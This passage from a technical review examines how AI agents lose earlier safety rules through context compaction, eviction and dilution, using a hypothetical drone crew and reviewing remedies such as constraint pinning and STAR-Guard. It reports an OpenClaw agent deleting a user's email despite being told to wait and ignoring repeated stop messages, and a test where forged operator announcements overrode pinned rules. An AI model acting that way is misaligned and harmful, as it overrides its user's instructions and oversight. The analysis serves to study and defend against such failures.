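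Some systems save memory through cache eviction, which deletes the stored keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. The model can then no longer attend to those tokens. If the system judges importance by how much attention a token has received so far, a hospital rule could seem unimportant because no route request has needed it yet.

Eviction is the hardest kind of removal for a user to notice. The crew's log and the request that the harness sent both contain the rule, so checking them would reveal truncation but not eviction. The loss may also be incomplete, because the model's representations of later tokens may already contain some of the rule's content. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use eviction, and the crew could not learn that decision from any of the settings above.

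### Compliance before and after compaction

Chen measured how compaction affects whether an agent follows rules. Each test session in the benchmark, ConstraintRot, begins with a rule and continues with harmless tasks until the history is long enough to compact. The user then asks for something that breaks the rule. A program checks the agent's final action, for example by testing whether an email's recipient is outside the company.

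Five of the nine tasks involve what Chen calls soft policies, which forbid things that would be fine elsewhere:

- sending email outside the company
- writing in a language other than English
- emailing a status report that belongs in another channel
- working on a database outside one region
- spending more than $100

The other four involve hard safety norms against deleting production data, reading a secret key, disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logging. Models often respect these norms without being given a rule.

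Seven models attempted each task three times under each condition. These are the percentages of runs that broke the rule:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
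| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Stating the rule prevented every violation, but compaction undid nearly two-thirds of that benefit. The paper's 1,323 sessions cover seven conditions, so each overall percentage in the table comes from 189 runs. A larger test of five models, with 54 runs per model and condition, found a rise of 37 points (95% interval: 31 to 43).

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never been given it. Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden task look normal. However, DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 of 27 runs after compaction and 10 of 27 when never given it, a difference that could be due to chance.

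Violations rose by 50 percentage points on the soft policies (52 violations in 105 runs) and by 6 on the hard norms (5 in 84), which gives the paper's ratio of 8.3. One more violation in the hard runs would have lowered the ratio to about 7, and one fewer would have raised it to about 10, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

The ratio also doesn't show that summaries preserve hard norms better. Because of its training, a model may refuse to disclose a social security number even if its context doesn't mention a rule. Training might also lead it to refuse to fly over a hospital, but not to reject a route that passes 600 m away, so it can apply an 800 m limit only if the limit is in its context.

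### Why summaries leave rules out

Chen argues that developers design compaction to keep the task going. When space is limited, the summariser prioritises the state of the task over a standing rule, because the rule is old and isn't the current step.

The evidence is strong that losing the rule causes the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought the figure back to zero. Across five models, another model judged whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Violations occurred in none of the 90 contexts that did and in 38% of the 315 that didn't. (Some of these contexts came from the paper's adversarial tests.)

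Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using only the soft policies. These are the percentages of runs with a violation, from 15 runs per combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's good record evidently depends on its own summaries, since it broke the rule in about half its runs when it worked from another model's summaries. Chen concludes that the failures come from the model that writes the summary rather than the model that acts on it. That is mostly right, but the acting model matters too. DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of its runs and Claude in only 33% when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

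The reason the summariser leaves the rule out is less certain. Anthropic's default prompt fits Chen's account. The summary's stated purpose is to let the model keep making progress on the task, and the prompt lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." but not standing rules. However, it also calls for anything that would be helpful, which ought to include them. An older default prompt from Anthropic calls for user preferences and promises made to the user, as well as a summary that lets the model resume the task immediately.

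Lack of space could explain much of the loss, even if models have no bias against keeping rules in summaries. When Chen cut the summary's limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A 15-word summary might omit almost anything. A fairer test of this explanation would include facts about the task that are as old as the rule, then compare how often the facts and the rule survive in summaries of the same length.

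Real products often allow much longer summaries than the benchmark's 300 words. OpenClaw's default limit is 16,000 characters, so a single compaction there may lose fewer rules than the benchmark suggests. But long sessions are compacted several times. If each compaction kept a rule 88% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of rules would remain after four. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% after four rounds.

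The violation rate also depends on how the software removes context and where the rule appears. Violations occurred in 38% of runs when the software kept only recent turns, in 26% when it wrote an ordinary summary, and in none when it always kept the oldest turn. The oldest turn contained the rule, so this last method would not have preserved an amendment given forty minutes later. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and by 33 when it was in a tool's output, but did not raise it when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved.

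Chen found the same failure in existing agent frameworks, testing each combination of model and framework 20 times. With LangMem's summariser, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of runs and GLM in 70%. DeepSeek broke it in every run with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages. Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, puts the rules back after each compaction.

### The OpenClaw email incident

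The best-known case outside a laboratory rests mainly on one person's account. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but the agent began deleting messages anyway. She wrote that the workflow had gone well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction.

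Her screenshot supports part of this. As Willison describes it, the agent is running commands to delete old email while she objects. At 6:00 pm she asks what is going on, at 6:01 she writes "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". She says she had to run to the computer to stop it.

The extent of the damage is unclear. Goldman's Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the researcher's entire inbox. A command visible in the screenshot targets only email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which is based on a single news report, says only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails. In *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, TechCrunch says it couldn't independently verify what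 happened to the inbox.

Yue attributes the failure to compaction. This is plausible, because her instruction was a soft policy in an ordinary message, the kind that was most vulnerable in Chen's tests. But an agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. The compacted context would show which happened, but the screenshot doesn't. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up in which Yue says she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act, whether or not the request to wait was still in its context.

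Losing the first instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop. Her stop messages were short and unambiguous, and they were new because she sent them during the deletions. Either they didn't reach the model in time, or the model received them and continued anyway.

An update released about a day later suggests that the earlier version of OpenClaw may have treated Yue's messages as ordinary chat, to be handled only after the agent had finished its work. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list new phrases that the program treats as commands to stop, including "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that", both of which Yue had sent. The notes don't mention her case, so this evidence is only suggestive. A log of the requests sent to the model between 6:00 and 6:03 would show whether they included her messages.

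## Ways to keep earlier information in use and how well they work

If the crew repeats the 800 m rule in the 09:30 message, the assistant should choose route C, whether compaction had removed the amendment or the model still had it but did not use it. But a person or program must have the current rule available and recognise that it applies to a question about the fastest route. Most remedies are attempts to automate that work. A few change how the model reads its context, and the strictest check the model's next action before it is carried out.

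### Restating the rule next to the decision

Shen and colleagues tried several kinds of help on Qwen3.5-4B, the model that most often broke old rules in their benchmark. All of these runs had the long history:

| Help given to the model | Finished safely | Finished but broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| A general reminder to follow earlier requirements | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| A summary in place of the history | 56.9% | 35.3% |
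| The three old messages that best matched the request's wording | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| The rule itself, repeated in the request | 82.5% | 2.5% |

Telling the model to look for old rules barely helped, while giving it the right rule removed most of the violations. Keyword search helped more than the reminder but less than supplying the rule. It would probably do worse for the drone, because "the fastest route to the survey point" has no words in common with a rule about a hospital, whereas a request to delete a file mentions the same file as the rule about backing it up.

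In a long session, the harness could restate rules on a schedule. Gamage recommends this, and the paper's abstract says that it restores compliance, but none of the experiment's three versions restated anything. The recommended intervals come from a calculation of when compliance with the ban on bullet points falls to 50%:

$$t^{*}=t_k+\frac{c_k-0.5}{c_k-c_{k+1}}\,(t_{k+1}-t_k)$$

Here $t_k$ is the last tested turn with compliance above 50%, $t_{k+1}$ is the next tested turn, and $c_k$ and $c_{k+1}$ are the compliance rates at those turns. Qwen 3.5 complied 60% of the time at turn 5 and 37% at turn 10, so its estimated compliance falls to 50% at about turn 7. For Mistral Large 3, this happens between turns 10 and 11. Gamage therefore suggests restating the rules at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral.

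These intervals look too long, because a model at the 50% point is already breaking the rule half the time. Qwen's figure also applies only to runs without added tool descriptions. With them, Qwen obeyed the ban in only 10% of summaries at turn 5. Token count predicted failures better than turn count, and Gamage converts Mistral's limit to about 15,000 tokens. The drone's feed produces that many in 37 minutes, so a harness on this schedule would restate the 08:40 amendment at about 09:17. It is unknown whether that would help. If the model uses bullet points because it is copying its own earlier replies, it may continue after the reminder, since those replies will still be in the context.

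The reminder also has to contain the current version of the rule. A harness that repeats the opening brief would put the obsolete 500 m figure right next to the route request.

### Recaps and checkpoints

When facts arrive over several turns, the user can repeat all of them in a last message. This recap recovered some of the lost accuracy in Laban and colleagues' tests. But users rarely know which message will be the last, so software would have to repeat the growing list on every turn. With eight facts arriving one at a time, the prompt would end up containing 36 statements of fact instead of eight. A recap also leaves the model's early answers in the conversation. Rewriting the whole conversation as one request, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues did, avoids that, but the rewrite can drop a fact.

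Kruthof's checkpoints brought the model back to the research brief after the second and fourth turns, while the user kept pressing for a more ambitious proposal. They probably raised the average score for keeping to the hard constraints by a little over a tenth of a point. The reported averages are almost the same, 3.46 out of 4 with checkpoints and 3.45 without, but the judging differed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored every model for the 3.45, while GPT-5.4, a stricter judge, scored Claude Sonnet's proposals for the 3.46. GPT-5.4 scored Sonnet 0.81 points lower on average, and Sonnet wrote about a seventh of the proposals, so the average without checkpoints would be roughly 3.33 if GPT-5.4 had scored Sonnet's proposals there too.

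The average gain was small, but the effect varied widely between models. When the same judge scored both sets of runs, Qwen3-235B's knows-but-violates rate was 55.4% without checkpoints and 36.0% with them, while Sonnet's fell less, from 98.7% to 86.8%. The rate barely changed for Gemini Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%) or Llama 3.3 70B (93.4% to 92.1%), and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini Pro. Sonnet improved more among runs whose final proposal fit within the output limit, from 26 violations in 26 runs to 11 in 20.

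Timing may explain part of the weak result. In 72% of the runs that another model classed as drifting, the first sign of drift appeared by the second turn, before the first checkpoint. More specific feedback didn't reliably work better. In another version, after each of the first five turns, GPT-5.4-mini named the constraints that the proposal had departed from. Flash-Lite's rate fell by 26 points (interval 8 to 44), but Sonnet, Llama and Qwen showed no detectable change. Kruthof treats the checkpoints as a diagnostic rather than a remedy and recommends checking the proposal itself against the constraints.

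Restating a rule worked far better in Shen and colleagues' benchmark, where no new request competed with the rule. A request for the fastest route does compete with the hospital rule, so restating that rule may help the crew less than the drop from 31.1% to 2.5% suggests.

### Reciting the evidence before solving the task

Du and colleagues had models do long-context tasks in two steps. The model first reads the whole context and recites whatever is relevant. It then answers from a new, much shorter prompt that contains only the recited text and the problem. This removes the irrelevant text that would otherwise separate the evidence from the question and draw attention away from the evidence.

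They tested this with Mistral 7B on school mathematics, using essays as filler. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Tokens of filler | Answering directly | Reciting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 |
| 7,500 | 43.4 | 66.7 |
| 15,000 | 41.6 | 69.1 |
| 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 |

Reciting reduced the loss between the shortest and longest prompts from 35 points to under 10. It also helped by nearly 6 points when there was no filler, so some of the gain is unrelated to length.

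GPT-4o gained much less. On the harder of two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark, reciting raised its accuracy by 2 to 4 points at every length tested. But reciting hardly reduced the loss from longer inputs. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 8.0 points when GPT-4o answered directly and by 7.8 when it recited first. Both models date from 2024, and a current model that loses little accuracy as inputs get longer would have less to recover.

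The procedure adds a second, short call to the model. A more serious weakness is that the second prompt leaves out anything the model failed to recite. Asked for the information relevant to the fastest route, the assistant might recite the three travel times and the location of the survey point but omit the hospital rule. It would then choose route A. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate retrieval, and they left the open models out of the RULER results because failed retrieval made those models score lower than they did when answering directly. The crew would be safer asking the assistant to list every constraint in force, whether or not it seems relevant.

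### Pinning constraints outside the summary

A reminder to follow earlier rules can't bring back a rule that compaction has removed, so some other part of the system has to keep a copy. Chen proposes constraint pinning, in which the harness stores the rules separately, leaves them out of what it summarises and inserts them word for word after each compaction. The harness also checks that the new context still contains them.

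The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. In Chen's main test, the violation rate was 30% after ordinary compaction and zero across 189 runs with the rule pinned. There were also no violations when the pinned rule was placed among 15 unrelated rules (60 runs for each variant of this test). Agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of permitted tasks, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context, so pinning did not make them refuse too much.

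The result of zero is partly due to the benchmark. The models tested never broke a rule that was still in their context, so restoring the rule was almost certain to work. A model that sometimes fails to apply rules in its context would still need another remedy.

Pinning failed in 17% of runs when the recent conversation contained a forged announcement, in the operator's name, that a new policy had replaced the pinned rules. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced the failure rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that changes to the rules need a trusted channel outside the text that the model reads. In the drone's case, the liaison officer could lift the restriction using a separate program that edits the pinned list. The assistant would then not have to judge whether a driver's report of an empty hospital affects the restriction.

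Amendments are a more ordinary problem, which the benchmark doesn't test because its rules stay the same throughout each session. If the harness pinned the 08:00 message but missed the one at 08:40, it would preserve the old 500 m figure through every compaction. Pinning also requires a rule that the harness can quote, so it wouldn't preserve the conclusion about the helipad that the assistant reached at 08:45 and recorded only in its reasoning.

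### STAR-Guard

Shen and colleagues combine a store of rules with a check on the agent's actions. Their system, STAR-Guard, has four steps:

1. As each user message arrives, a language model decides whether it contains a safety rule that should outlast the current turn. If it does, the model records the rule's scope (what it covers), its trigger (the kind of action it applies to) and its content. It also writes a check that a program can run, naming the tools and targets involved.
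2. When a later message starts or resumes a task, a model compares the task with the stored rules and activates those whose scope and trigger both match.
3. The software adds the active rules to the request, so that the agent reads them next to the task.
4. Before any action runs, an ordinary program compares it with the active rules. It blocks a prohibited action. If the agent has skipped a required step, the program carries out that step and checks the action again.

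For example, a user wants a data file backed up before an agent deletes it. The rule's scope is that file, its trigger is deletion, and its content is the instruction to make a backup first. When the user returns to the task 84 messages later, the software restores the rule. If the agent still tries to delete the file straight away, the software checks for a backup of that file, ignoring backups of other files. It finds none, so it makes one before allowing the deletion.

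STAR-Guard cut GPT-5.5's rule violation rate from 12.4% to zero across 515 long-history runs and raised the share of tasks it finished safely from 76.3% to 94.0%. With STAR-Guard, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 also had no violations, while the violation rate was 0.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.2% for Qwen 3.6, 1.9% for Qwen3.5-4B and 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rules cut violations from 31.1% to 4.3%, checking actions cut them to 2.1%, and doing both cut them to 1.9%. Checking alone worked almost as well as doing both, but it may be less effective for other kinds of rules. Every rule in the benchmark requires one action before another, so the program can supply an action the agent left out. When a rule prohibits an action, the program can only block it. If the assistant proposed route B, for example, the program could block it, but the crew would still have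 no route. Restoring the 800 m rule would matter more there, because it might lead the assistant to propose C in the first place.

### What zero violations can establish

If the true violation rate were 0.58%, 515 independent runs would still produce no violations about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. At eight route requests a day, that rate would mean roughly a 4.5% chance of at least one violation each day. The runs also weren't fully independent, because they were 103 scenarios repeated five times each. If all five repetitions of a scenario always turned out the same way, the test would amount to 103 runs, and a rate as high as 2.9% would be hard to rule out. Neither figure applies to kinds of rules missing from the benchmark.

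STAR-Guard also comes with a formal guarantee:

$$\text{the program executes } a \;\Longrightarrow\; \phi_r(a)=1 \text{ for every active rule } r$$

where $\phi_r(a)=1$ means that action $a$ passes the check for rule $r$. The guarantee covers only active rules, and it assumes that the language models in the first two steps extracted, translated and activated them correctly.

If extraction misses a rule, the system never stores it, so the software can neither restore the rule nor check actions against it. The agent then has only the original message to rely on, if that is still in its context. Suppose extraction missed one rule in 50, and GPT-5.5 broke the missed rules at its usual rate of 12.4%. The overall violation rate would be about 0.25%, and a test of 515 independent runs would still find no violations more than a quarter of the time.

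The hospital amendment would be hard to handle. The extracting model sees the current message, the available tools and the state of the environment, but not the earlier conversation. If the crew wrote "make that 800 m from now on", it could not tell what "that" referred to. Its instructions let it record a new requirement, a new prohibition or nothing, but not that a message changes or lifts an old rule. With both distances in the library, the stricter one would apply, which is right at 08:40. But after the liaison officer lifted the restriction, the program might go on blocking routes that were now allowed. The check also matches named tools and targets, so someone would have to add a calculation of how close a route comes to the hospital.

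This method requires an extra model call for every user message and another for every task. But compaction can't delete the stored rules, and the final check works regardless of why the agent overlooked a rule.

### Changing the model

Developers can also train models to use long contexts better. Retrieval has improved greatly, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show, but the drone needs more than retrieval. Du and colleagues argue that developers tend to improve long-context retrieval and short-context problem solving separately, and that a model can excel at both and still fail to solve a problem in a long context. Training on tasks that require retrieval and problem solving together in a long context would address this more directly. However, only the developer can do this training, and a new version can be worse than the last, as Claude Opus 4.7 was at retrieval.

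Another approach leaves the model's weights alone and changes the attention scores while it runs. If dilution weakens a rule because competing tokens accumulate, the software can raise the rule's score as the context grows. In the earlier one-token example, the rule had a lead of $d$ over every other token. Adding $\beta\ln(n/n_0)$ to its score, where $n_0$ is the context's length at the start and $n$ its length now, gives it a weight of

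$$w=\frac{e^{d}(n/n_0)^{\beta}}{e^{d}(n/n_0)^{\beta}+n-1}$$

With $d=8$, the rule's weight is 60% at 2,000 tokens. At 38,000 tokens, it is 7% if $\beta=0$, about 25% if $\beta=0.5$, and still 60% if $\beta=1$.

Xiang found that a mild correction of this kind made small models follow instructions better but predict text slightly worse. The models also began to echo the instruction in their replies. The correction plausibly caused this, because stronger attention to a passage also makes its words more likely to reappear. The crew could get a plan that keeps mentioning 800 m, whether or not its waypoints respect that figure.

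In multi-turn conversations, adherence tended to improve, but no more than when Xiang applied a constant boost of the same average size. The benefit therefore seems to come from increasing attention to the instruction overall, not from offsetting dilution as the context grows. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have. The software must also identify which tokens to boost, and boosting the whole opening brief would also strengthen the old 500 m figure.

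### Comparing the remedies

The effects in this table come from different models and tasks, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Kind of loss | Measured effect | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the current rule in the request | Weakened use, or a rule known but not applied | Violations fell from 31.1% to 2.5% (Qwen3.5-4B) and from 12.4% to 1.0% (GPT-5.5) | Few tokens, but someone must know which rule applies |
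| Restating rules on a schedule | Weakened use | Proposed, not tested | Few tokens each time; may repeat an obsolete rule |
| Recapping all earlier turns | Information spread over turns | Recovered some of the lost accuracy | Prompts grow; old answers stay in the context |
| Checkpoints | Rule known but not applied | Average adherence rose by a little over 0.1 out of 4, with little or no change in several models | Extra turns; often too late |
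| Reciting the evidence first | Weakened use in long prompts | Mistral 7B rose from 35.5% to 66.7%; GPT-4o gained up to 4 points | A second model call; loses whatever the model doesn't recite |
| Constraint pinning | Removal by compaction | Violations fell from 30% to 0% in 189 runs | About 47 tokens; vulnerable to forged updates, and untested with amendments |
| STAR-Guard | Rule known but not applied, or removed | Violations fell from 12.4% to 0% (GPT-5.5); between 0% and 7.2% remained in other models | Extra model calls; no protection for a rule that extraction misses |
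| Long-context training | Weakened use | Large gains in retrieval; effect on applying rules unclear | Only the developer can do it; a new version may be worse |
| Rescaling attention | Dilution | Better adherence in small models | Slightly worse text prediction and echoed instructions; needs access to the model |

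## Combining live tactical data with earlier constraints

The researchers who tested these remedies mostly used office tasks, mathematics problems and invented research plans. The drone's crew has a harder combination, a rule set in advance and a feed of positions and sightings that never stops. Armed forces are building systems that may face the same combination, and the argument for worrying about them has four premises:

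1. Some constraints reach the model only as text near the start of its context.
2. Live data enter the same context.
3. Under those conditions, constraints lapse often enough to matter.
4. Nothing between the model's output and the resulting action reliably catches the lapse.

If all four are true of a system, some of its recommendations will break rules that are still in force, and some of those recommendations will be carried out. If a check caught every breach, for example, none would be carried out, however badly the model handled its context.

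How often constraints lapse and how often someone catches the lapse are both matters of degree. Suppose that on $n$ occasions a day an old constraint rules out an option that the latest request favours. The assistant breaks the constraint with probability $e$ each time, and a person or program catches a breach with probability $c$. The expected number of breaches that get through each day is

$$B=n\,e\,(1-c)$$

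With eight route requests a day, a 1% chance of a breach on each and a check that catches nine breaches in ten, $B$ is 0.008, or about one missed breach every four months. With a thousand requests a day, the check would miss about one breach a day. The share of breaches the check catches, $c$, has to be measured on cases where the assistant did break a rule, because a reviewer who approves hundreds of good routes may still miss a bad one.

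### Constraints that exist only as text

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest public example of a constraint in a prompt. It describes a research system that connected six language models to simulated drones and gave them missions, such as covering an area or flying in formation, which ran without human involvement once they began. The software first loads a core prompt that describes the model's role, its tools and the limits on its actions, such as a minimum distance between drones to prevent collisions.

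An engineer might object that a safety distance shouldn't be left to a prompt when flight software can enforce it. In the swarm system, the program that passes commands to each drone already rejects a takeoff without a positive altitude. Public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, the command and intelligence platform that Palantir built for the US military, also suggest that ordinary software performs many of its functions. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, users compare the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. A program can filter on quantities like these without a language model.

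But this works only for a rule in a form the program can use. The hospital amendment arrived at 08:40 as a sentence, and the US military wants to give more of its orders that way. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) cites a $100 million prize from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for software that directs unmanned vehicles. The unit wants people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. Such a constraint exists only as a sentence until a person or a program translates it into a number and a place.

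There is no public account of how systems now in service store their rules, whether the software summarises long sessions, or who can change a rule during one. A restriction on a hospital, for example, could be in a prompt, a database, ordinary program code or all three. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* noted in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was deploying its AI tools. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays newspaper reports that Claude works inside Maven and that the system uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. It doesn't explain where the system keeps the rules for that assessment. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform from Anduril, relies on a language-model agent.

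The first premise is therefore true of at least one published research design and plausible for systems that take orders in plain language, but it is unproven for any system in service.

### Live data in the same context

The swarm system's software appends telemetry, sensor readings and event notices to the model's context, and the model uses them in its next round of reasoning. As in the drone crew's session, the safety distance stays near the start of the context while the text after it grows.

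The Pentagon's Agent Network, announced on 25 June 2026, may work similarly. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* presents it as a key part of the department's AI strategy. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that the network's agents will continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational networks and turn what they find into options for commanders. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, says humans supervise the agents.

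Continuous scanning doesn't require a growing context, though. For each scan, the software could build a new prompt from the current rules and the latest positions in a database, then ask the model for options. The prompt might then stay at 3,000 tokens all day, which would limit both dilution and the buildup of outdated reports. It isn't clear from public descriptions of Agent Network which method it uses.

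Starting afresh also requires choosing which rules to put in each new prompt, and a search based on the request's wording could miss the hospital rule.

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that partly separates the rules from the live data. The assistant, from the simulation company CAE and the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, helps someone guard a sensitive site. One model reads the mission goals, each unit's capabilities and the operational rules, then writes a full plan in about two minutes. Each time the simulation's event log changes, a faster model uses the plan to suggest the next step within about ten seconds. A third model answers questions.

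This keeps the event log from accumulating after the original rules in the planning model's context. But if the faster model gets the rules only through the plan, it misses anything the plan leaves out. For example, the plan might include "use route C" without mentioning the hospital, just as a summary can keep a decision and omit the reason.

A system given a fresh prompt still has to combine earlier constraints with new data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an analyst who asks a system for ways to strike a target. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already in the area. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm.

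Suppose the commander had set a limit on civilian harm an hour earlier. The analyst's latest request mentions aircraft but not that limit, so something has to apply the limit to the new options. The memo doesn't discuss this case. Its technical failure modes include poisoned training data, misleading sensor inputs and misaligned goals, but not an instruction that stops being followed during a session.

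### Budgets in travel plans

No public study appears to have measured how often a model breaks an earlier rule while following a live military feed, so evidence for the third premise has to come from other tasks. One such task is planning a trip on a budget that the user states at the start and the model must stay within as search results accumulate.

Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, compared one model that planned a trip day by day with a system that divided the work. In their system, a coordinator splits up the trip, separate planners handle the days in parallel, and a shared ledger outside their contexts records what they have spent. The ledger is supposed to reject any booking that would take the total over budget. These are the percentages of five-day trips that satisfied the budget:

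| | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner for the whole trip | 98 | 76 | 42 |
| Separate planners with a shared ledger | 99 | 95 | 91 |

Bui and colleagues hypothesize that the fall from 98% to 42% comes from "constraint drift", in which search results and reasoning dilute the model's attention to the budget. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

Spending also accumulates, which provides a simpler explanation. A planner that has $2,000 for five days and spends $440 a day will have spent $440 after day 1, $1,320 after day 3 and $2,200 after day 5. It would pass a budget check on days 1 and 3 and fail on day 5, although it never changed its behaviour and might have been able to quote the budget throughout.

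One of their experiments supports this explanation. When they removed the coordinator but kept the separate planners and the ledger, the share of plans that exceeded the budget rose from 4.1% to 28.4%. Poor division of the money was apparently enough to cause the failure without a long history, since each day planner still had its own short context.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. If the ledger rejects every booking that would exceed the budget, it is unclear how 4.1% of the full system's plans could still go over it. The breakdown by difficulty also adds up to 108 successful plans out of 180, or 60%, but the headline success rate for the same 180 requests is 52.78%. The models are also small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a context window of 8,192 tokens.

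For the drone, the result matters most for constraints on a running total, such as battery charge or flying time. An early decision can use up too much of either, and an external ledger can show what is left. But Route B passes 600 m from the hospital however carefully the assistant planned its earlier routes, so the 42% can't be used to estimate how often the assistant would respect the 800 m rule late in the session.

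### An obstacle that a robot arm must not touch

An object that a robot has to avoid is a closer match to the hospital. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot arm by writing programs. In each of 32 tasks, the robot had to move something without touching a nearby obstacle, such as a wine bottle or a mug. A run counted as a collision if the obstacle moved more than 1 mm.

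The prompt prohibited touching the obstacle, but the model often mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning and then hit it. Xu and colleagues added two safeguards. The first locates the target and the obstacle and draws boxes around them. The model proposes a route, and a program outside the model rejects it and makes the model plan again if the gripper or the object it holds would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The second safeguard chooses how to grasp or release the object so that the gripper stays away from the obstacle.

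The software keeps the obstacle's box outside the conversation, so a growing context cannot weaken it. These are the results with GPT-6 Astra, as percentages of 320 runs:

| Set-up | Task completed | Obstacle not moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 34.4 | 62.5 | 30.9 |
| Model with stored skills | 50.0 | 34.4 | 18.8 |
| Stored skills and the grasping safeguard | 56.9 | 49.4 | 39.4 |
| Stored skills and the route safeguard | 74.4 | 80.0 | 64.4 |
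| Stored skills and both safeguards | 81.2 | 91.9 | 78.1 |

Xu and colleagues observe that an episode can last hundreds of steps. By the time the arm approaches the obstacle, the context contains tens of thousands of tokens and the rule is near the beginning. However, they never varied the length of the context, which makes the robot a less useful analogue for the drone. Their main explanation is that the model doesn't give the rule enough priority when it plans.

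That explanation accounts for the effect of the stored skills better than a loss of old text does. With these skills, the model completed more tasks but avoided the obstacle much less often, partly because without them it often failed before it got near the obstacle. But when the obstacle stood next to the target, the share of runs that finished the task safely also fell, from 30.6% to 11.9%. The model was replaying movements from scenes that had no obstacle. A drone assistant with a saved flight plan for route A could make the same mistake five minutes after receiving the hospital rule.

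The safeguards keep a rule outside the context, but they also measure where things are, reject bad routes and make the model try again. Their success therefore can't show how much keeping the rule outside the context helps. To separate these effects, researchers would have to keep the same tools and checks but store the obstacle's position only in the conversation.

Some of these findings apply to the drone, because the hospital rule also concerns distance and applies separately to each route. GPT-6 Astra retrieves old text from very long prompts almost perfectly, so the collisions show that good retrieval isn't enough to make a model obey a spatial rule. But a robot has to judge clearance from camera images, while the drone assistant may have coordinates. Every robot task also placed the obstacle where it was likely to interfere, and nobody amended the rule during a run. Neither the 34.4%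 nor the 42% from the travel plans predicts how well the drone assistant would follow the hospital rule.

Shen and colleagues' benchmark remains the best measurement of how a rule's age affects whether models follow it. GPT-5.5 broke old rules in 12.4% of runs there. If the drone assistant broke the hospital rule at the same rate, with eight requests a day and a check that caught nine in ten breaches, about one breach would get through every ten days. A system with that record would need a better check or a better way to supply the rule. Nobody knows whether the rate for a military assistant would be close to 12.4%.

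### Military trials and a claim about context rot

Price and colleagues tested their assistant on ten CAE employees, none of whom had military experience. The participants guarded the simulated site with and without AI help, facing five threats in ten minutes under low demand and fourteen under high demand. The assistant's suggestions were credible but did not measurably improve response times or outcomes.

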